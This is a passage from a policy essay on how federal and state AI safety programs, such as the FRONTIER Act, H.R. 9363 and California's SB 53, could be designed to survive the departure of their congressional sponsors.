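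Pho also points out that Wiener is a freshman who isn't guaranteed much power over the subject. Research on legislative effectiveness supports this caution, since House members usually become far more effective only when they get a chair. Wiener hopes for a seat on a select committee on AI if the Democrats create one. House select committees can hold hearings and collect evidence but usually can't write legislation, so a seat would put him in roughly the position Gore was in when he defended climate research in 1982, except that Gore chaired his subcommittee.

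Support for AI safety legislation is now fairly broad. Both finalists in San Francisco wanted regulation, the winner in Manhattan had cosponsored a state law, and members of both parties introduced the shutdown bill in July. The proposal for a federal regulator did not depend on Wiener winning, because Khanna had already made one. Asteroid surveys had much less support when Brown took them up, with hardly any backers outside one House committee.

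Sustained work on the subject is concentrated among far fewer members, especially on the Republican side. Democrats will hold the majority, but a bill will still need Trump's signature, and most will need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Portman and Romney have left the Senate and Tillis is leaving, so Hawley will be the Republican senator with the longest record of sponsoring these bills. From January he will be in the minority and will no longer chair a subcommittee. Moran, who worked with Romney in 2024, is still in the Senate and could reintroduce their bill, but he has not made AI safety his main cause.

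## Ways to make an AI safety program outlast its sponsor

Sponsors can use several methods to help an AI safety program survive their departure. Older risk programs used most of these methods at some point, and several federal proposals from 2026 already use some of them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside checks. The House science committee worked on a separate bill, H.R. 9363, to give the Commerce Department's AI testing center a basis in law. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over another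 bill. The House bills will expire in January unless Congress passes them before then.

None of these devices can make a program permanent. Political scientists use the term "deck stacking" for writing procedures into a law so that it keeps favoring its supporters' interests after they have gone. In their 2013 article *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer accept that this sometimes works but think its theorists overrate it. Opponents often get some of their own preferences into the same law, and later officials can undo what the drafters intended. George H. W. Bush was vice president when Congress reformed the tax code in 1986, yet as president he pushed for new corporate loopholes that undermined the reform.

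### Duties with a date

A law can give an agency a specific task with a deadline. If the agency misses the deadline, someone harmed by the delay can ask a federal court to order the work, as environmental groups did over the climate assessment in 2007. Courts are much less willing to supervise how well an agency runs a program, so the duty has to be narrow enough for a judge to tell whether the agency has done it.

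The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to issue rules on the minimum content of developers' safety plans, on licensing the outside organizations that check them, and on how large a change to a model or plan must be to trigger further duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). H.R. 9363, as rewritten in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would allow 60 days to establish the testing center and three months to appoint its director, both from the date the bill becomes law. Counting from that date avoids the flaw in the 2022 catastrophe act, whose later deadlines depended on a plan that apparently nobody wrote.

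H.R. 9363 is much vaguer about what the center must do once it exists. The director would have to evaluate AI systems, but the bill doesn't say how many or how often, and publishing the results is optional. An administration could open the center on time, test one model a year and withhold the findings, and a court would have little basis to object. The existing center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A duty to publish an evaluation of each leading developer's newest model every year would be far easier to enforce.

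Lawsuits to enforce even a well-written deadline are slow, and a judge can order an agency to issue a rule but can't ensure that the rule is good. Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. A general fear of an AI catastrophe would probably not qualify, but a research group might have a case if it could not get a document that the law required the agency to publish.

### Money for more than one year

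The simplest financial protection is an authorization that names an amount for several years. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan set the amount at $100 million a year through 2029, but the FRONTIER Act authorizes nothing, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Congress gave the asteroid survey a similar duty without money in 2005, so its supporters had no figure to press for. Appropriators can also make money available for several years at a time, which might keep a testing program running through one unfavorable budget but probably not three.

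Fees can replace some of the yearly funding. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines. Companies accept these fees because they cannot sell a drug without approval and want a quick decision. An AI developer has no similar reason to want a well-funded testing center, because none of the House proposals would require federal approval before a model's release. The FRONTIER Act allows fees only to offset the cost of handling developers' disclosure statements.

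Independent funding also does not protect a program from a hostile leader. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its funds from the Federal Reserve so that it would not need an appropriation. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to take the next payment, and that summer Congress lowered the limit on what the bureau could draw.

The FRONTIER Act would protect its program mainly by keeping some of the cost out of the federal budget. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI would have to hire a licensed verification organization to assess their safety measures continuously. The assessments could therefore continue in a year when Congress gave the Commerce Department no money for them. But the developers would be paying their own assessors, and so few companies are that large that losing one client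 could ruin a verifier. The bill's sponsors evidently saw this problem, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent.

### Sponsors in both parties

A program with several sponsors can lose one and still have someone to request its funding or defend it against an attack. Sponsors on different committees can also follow different bills, as Pete Domenici could for the Nunn–Lugar extension because he sat on the Appropriations Committee. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

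A calculation with made-up risks illustrates how much extra sponsors help. Suppose a sponsor has a 10 percent chance of leaving Congress each year. The chance of still serving after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If three such sponsors leave independently, the chance that all three have gone by then is 0.65³, or 28 percent, so the chance that at least one remains is 72 percent.

But sponsors from the same party do not leave independently, because a wave election can remove many of them at once. Suppose that half of each sponsor's risk comes from such a wave, so that in any year there is a 5 percent chance that all three lose together. Each sponsor still has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. The chance of no wave in ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent, and without a wave there is a 93 percent chance that at least one of the three survives the ordinary risks. Multiplying these gives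 a 56 percent chance that at least one sponsor remains after ten years, well below the 72 percent if their departures were independent. Replacing one of the three with a member of the other party, who is not affected by the wave, raises that chance to 67 percent.

| Sponsors at the start | At least one left after 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 73% | 35% | 4% |
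| Three, leaving independently | 98% | 72% | 12% |
| Three exposed to the same wave | 85% | 56% | 10% |
| Two exposed to the same wave, one not | 96% | 67% | 12% |

The example overstates the program's chances by counting sponsors as useful for as long as they hold a seat, although a member who no longer chairs a committee or has lost interest may achieve little. It also understates those chances by assuming that nobody ever recruits a replacement. Over 30 years, recruiting matters more than the number of sponsors at the start, since even with three independent sponsors there is only a 12 percent chance that at least one still holds a seat.

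The evidence on whether two-party laws last longer is mixed. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only the majority supported. But Patashnik and Zelizer describe a study by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, which found that laws passed when one party controlled the whole government were more likely to keep their original form. These results are compatible because opponents who helped pass a law have less reason to repeal it, while a party that governs alone can write a more coherent law that needs less fixing later. An AI law passed in 2027 would need the support of a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, so it might be unlikely to be repealed but quite likely to need amendment.

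The main drawback of a two-party approach is that either party can stop the work. In late September Cruz and Klobuchar told reporters that their committee would do nothing before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any drafting session would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between an election and the new Congress. He will lose the chair in January because Democrats will have the majority.

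### A permanent office

An office with career civil servants, who stay when the administration changes, can request its own budget, preserve the knowledge of why a rule exists, and warn friendly members of Congress about threats to the program. The Planetary Defense Coordination Office did some of this for the asteroid survey, even with only one full-time civil servant.

The federal AI testing center shows how fragile an office is without a statute. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited those two advisers to help manage the center six months earlier. *US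 AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays these details from The Information and uses the center's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the center still had no permanent leader. It might do useful work from the White House, but it would struggle to publish a finding that embarrassed the president.

Since 2024, Congress has had a bill that would give the center a legal basis. The June draft included that bill's text, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act leaves the center out and gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, a position the bill creates in one line of its definitions. The June draft would have let the center pay technical experts more than the normal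 civil service scale, but the FRONTIER Act has no such provision. The Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries but would not confirm this one, so senators would lose a chance to question each appointee in public. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, a new office would spend much of the first 180 days finding a leader and staff, while the rules fell due.

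H.R. 9363 does better on staffing. It would place the center in the National Institute of Standards and Technology and allow up to 15 experts to earn as much as the vice president. It would also require a yearly report to Congress on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. But the center's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law. If the president signed it this December, it would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year the bill authorizes money for. A sponsor with a 10 percent yearly risk of leaving would have a 59 percent chance of still being there to argue for renewal.

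In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Eric Patashnik said that if Congress has to make some programs temporary, he would choose those with a strong constituency, such as dental care for the elderly, because their recipients will demand renewal. He said programs with scattered beneficiaries should be as close to permanent as possible, or last at least a decade. The beneficiaries of AI testing are very scattered, so by this reasoning five years is too short for an AI testing program.

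Even if H.R. 9363 became law, a director could still resign. The bill expressly denies the center any power to make or enforce rules. Developers would submit their models under voluntary agreements, and no government could use what they shared to regulate them.

### Congressional staff and fellowships

Terry Dawson, who drafted the first asteroid instruction, worked for a committee and understood the subject well enough to turn the engineers' paper into legislative text. Few offices have someone who could do this for AI. House personal staff stay in Congress for just over two years on average, and AI companies pay much more.

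Fellowships fill part of the gap by paying technical specialists to work in Congress, usually for about a year. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service supports fellows who work on AI and other emerging technologies in Congress, federal agencies and research organizations. Some fellows later take permanent jobs, and one who moves to another office can interest a new member in AI testing. A fellow could also write to ask why a report is late, which a busy member might never do.

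The main criticism concerns who pays. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding Horizon fellows in offices shaping AI policy. Critics argued that this steered Congress away from present harms such as discrimination and towards speculative catastrophes. They also argued that it steered Congress towards licensing rules that could protect the leading companies from competition. Horizon has said that its funders play no part in choosing or placing fellows. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to pay for other AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

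Fellows can share some of a donor's views without being told to, because a foundation can choose which kind of program to support and influence who applies. But offices without fellows are also subject to outside influence, because they rely more on lobbyists, and AI companies can afford to hire many. Paying for technical committee staff with public money would avoid most of the concern about donors and keep people for longer, although a new majority could cut the posts, as Republicans cut committee staff in 1995.

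### Beneficiaries with a stake in the program

Small programs often survive because a few people care about them intensely and everyone else barely notices. *Why Budget Line Items Don't Die* (Drutman, 2011) describes a federal program that promotes American farm products abroad. Farm groups threaten to withdraw votes and donations from any member of Congress who opposes it, while almost no taxpayer would base a vote on it. The essay also mentions a research center in Honolulu whose champion was Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. The farm program was safer because its supporters' influence did not depend on who chaired one committee.

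AI safety has the opposite arrangement. The public gains a little protection that it cannot see, while a few wealthy developers bear the costs. Patashnik lists this mix of scattered benefits and concentrated losses among the warning signs that a policy will not last. He adds that durable policies encourage companies to make investments that are hard to reverse.

Independent verification could make an AI safety program less dependent on its sponsor. If the FRONTIER Act passed, verification firms would hire staff and build laboratories on the assumption that developers had to use them, so they would lobby against repeal. University groups and national laboratories with testing contracts might lobby to keep the Commerce center. Developers that had already paid for compliance might want the rules to stay so that newer competitors had to follow them too.

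Supporters who profit from a program may defend their income more reliably than they defend safety. A verification firm would have good reason to oppose the repeal of audits but much less reason to support stricter audits that its clients disliked. Groups without a financial stake are a useful balance. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies joined AI safety organizations in asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Such groups cannot make a senator worry about losing a local factory, but they have members in every state, and a verifier's clients cannot pressure them.

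### State laws as a reserve

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would stay in force if a federal program lost its funding or a president ignored it. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. State laws can lose their champions too, but rarely all in the same year. A developer that must report an incident to California has to investigate it and write it up even if no federal official wants the report.

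State laws can't serve as a reserve if Congress overrides them. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Among the laws it would have overridden were a California requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of another on marking AI-generated images, audio and video, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft giving the government that power would also override state AI laws.

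The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on a narrower range of subjects, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. According to Trahan's office, the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. All three laws already exist, which makes the word "new" awkward, and commentators have read the clause both as a ban on future laws and as a way to displace these three. If Congress passed it unchanged, a court would probably have to decide which reading is correct.

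A bigger problem is that preemption applies even without funding. A developer facing a state penalty could cite the federal law in court, even if the under secretary's office was empty and the federal rules were two years late. This could leave the country with neither the state duties nor a working federal replacement. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, but they could not write the missing federal rules.

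Congress could delay preemption until the federal rules are in force and end it if the program loses its funding. The September letter asked for something simpler, a federal minimum that states may exceed. LawAI, a legal research organization, recommended that Congress reject the June draft as written but pass a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Developers reasonably complain about having to follow many different state rules, and preemption is what the industry most wants from Congress. Sponsors who refuse to offer any preemption may therefore be giving up their best way to win Republican votes.

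### The case for a single champion

A committed champion can often act faster than a coalition. Gore needed no partner in the other party to hold the 1982 hearing that helped save carbon dioxide research. Nunn did need Lugar in 1991, but they won the Senate vote within two weeks of Nunn's first defeat because they didn't wait for the administration or a wider alliance. If the two senators had spent a year designing a perfect structure, some of the Soviet weapons might have been harder to find.

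Scott Wiener makes a similar argument about AI. Lotz reports that he warned that lawmakers cannot spend another year or two deciding what to do about AI systems that improve themselves. The stalled talks between Cruz and Klobuchar somewhat support his argument. Obernolte and Trahan are better evidence for coalitions, since they went from a public draft to a bill with six sponsors in seven weeks. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and four months later theirs is still not law.

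Winning broad support can also weaken a bill. The June draft protected employees across the AI industry who reported dangers, and barred employers from making them sign away their rights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another essay on the FRONTIER Act, calls these the draft's best-designed provisions and notes that the July bill contains none of them. That bill would let members of the public report incidents in confidence, but an employee who did so could still lose their job. It also dropped the $100 million a year. Nobody has shown that the sponsors traded either provision for votes, and the same seven weeks also brought improvements. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, praised the narrower preemption and stronger auditing in a statement on Capitol Releases. AVERI has an interest in auditing, but consultation still seems to have improved some parts of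 the bill while others were lost.

The most serious argument against making a rule last is that the rule may be a bad one. The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model would fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring it back in. Congress has been slow to make such changes before. By 2002, astronomers were asking for a search for smaller asteroids, but Congress took more than three years to pass the law that changed the target.

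H.R. 9363 handles this better by requiring the director to publish a definition of the systems it covers and update it as needed. In general it makes sense to put the duty, the deadline and the office in the statute, and to leave the technical thresholds to someone who can raise or lower them. A hostile official could raise the thresholds until the law covered nobody. Requiring public notice and written reasons for each change would make such abuse easier to see but would not prevent it.

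### Whether the danger is years or decades away

If dangerous AI is likely within about three years, relying on a single sponsor is reasonable. In the illustrative example, one sponsor has a 73 percent chance of still serving then. Two more would improve the odds, but probably not by enough to justify passing the law a year later. Congress would do better to use what already exists, including the state laws and the testing center's staff, than to build a new office. Training a generation of congressional staff or waiting for a verification industry to grow would take too long.

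If the danger is 20 or 30 years away, nearly all of today's sponsors will have left before the program matters most. Starting the program quickly would then matter little, and it would be worth taking a few more years to win support from both parties. The program will also need an office that is hard to abolish, a source of new advocates, and rules that officials can revise many times.

The dates are uncertain, and sponsors in a hurry can still include the devices that take almost no time and leave the slower work for later. It takes only a few lines to give each duty its own deadline, authorize a sum of money, require Senate confirmation and leave state laws in place until federal rules replace them, though opponents may fight over every line. Even sponsors who expect the danger soon have a reason to care about durability, because someone will have to keep testing powerful AI systems after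 they arrive.

### Donors and companies as patrons

Much of the support for AI safety work outside government comes from a few sources. Moskovitz's foundation has paid for fellowships and research, and Anthropic is a major funder of the group that spent heavily for Wiener and Alex Bores. A program that relied on one of these sources instead of a senator would still depend on a single sponsor, and that sponsor could leave more quickly. A retiring senator usually gives months of notice, but a donor can stop giving at any time. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed a group that lobbied Congress for pandemic preparedness. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the group lost its main backer within days.

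Unlike a legislative champion, a donor cannot call a hearing or amend a bill, but it can help several members at once. The staff and research it pays for may also remain useful after the money stops. A company is a riskier donor than a foundation because the program may have to investigate it. The voluntary agreements in H.R. 9363 would create the same problem even without a donation, because a developer unhappy with one test could decline to take part in the next.

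The best way to check whether a program can outlast its sponsor is to ask what would happen if its largest backer left. A fellowship with five funders of similar size could continue at a smaller scale, and so could a testing center with an appropriation and a legal right to examine models. If the work would stop, the program still depends on a single backer, even if that backer is not the original sponsor.
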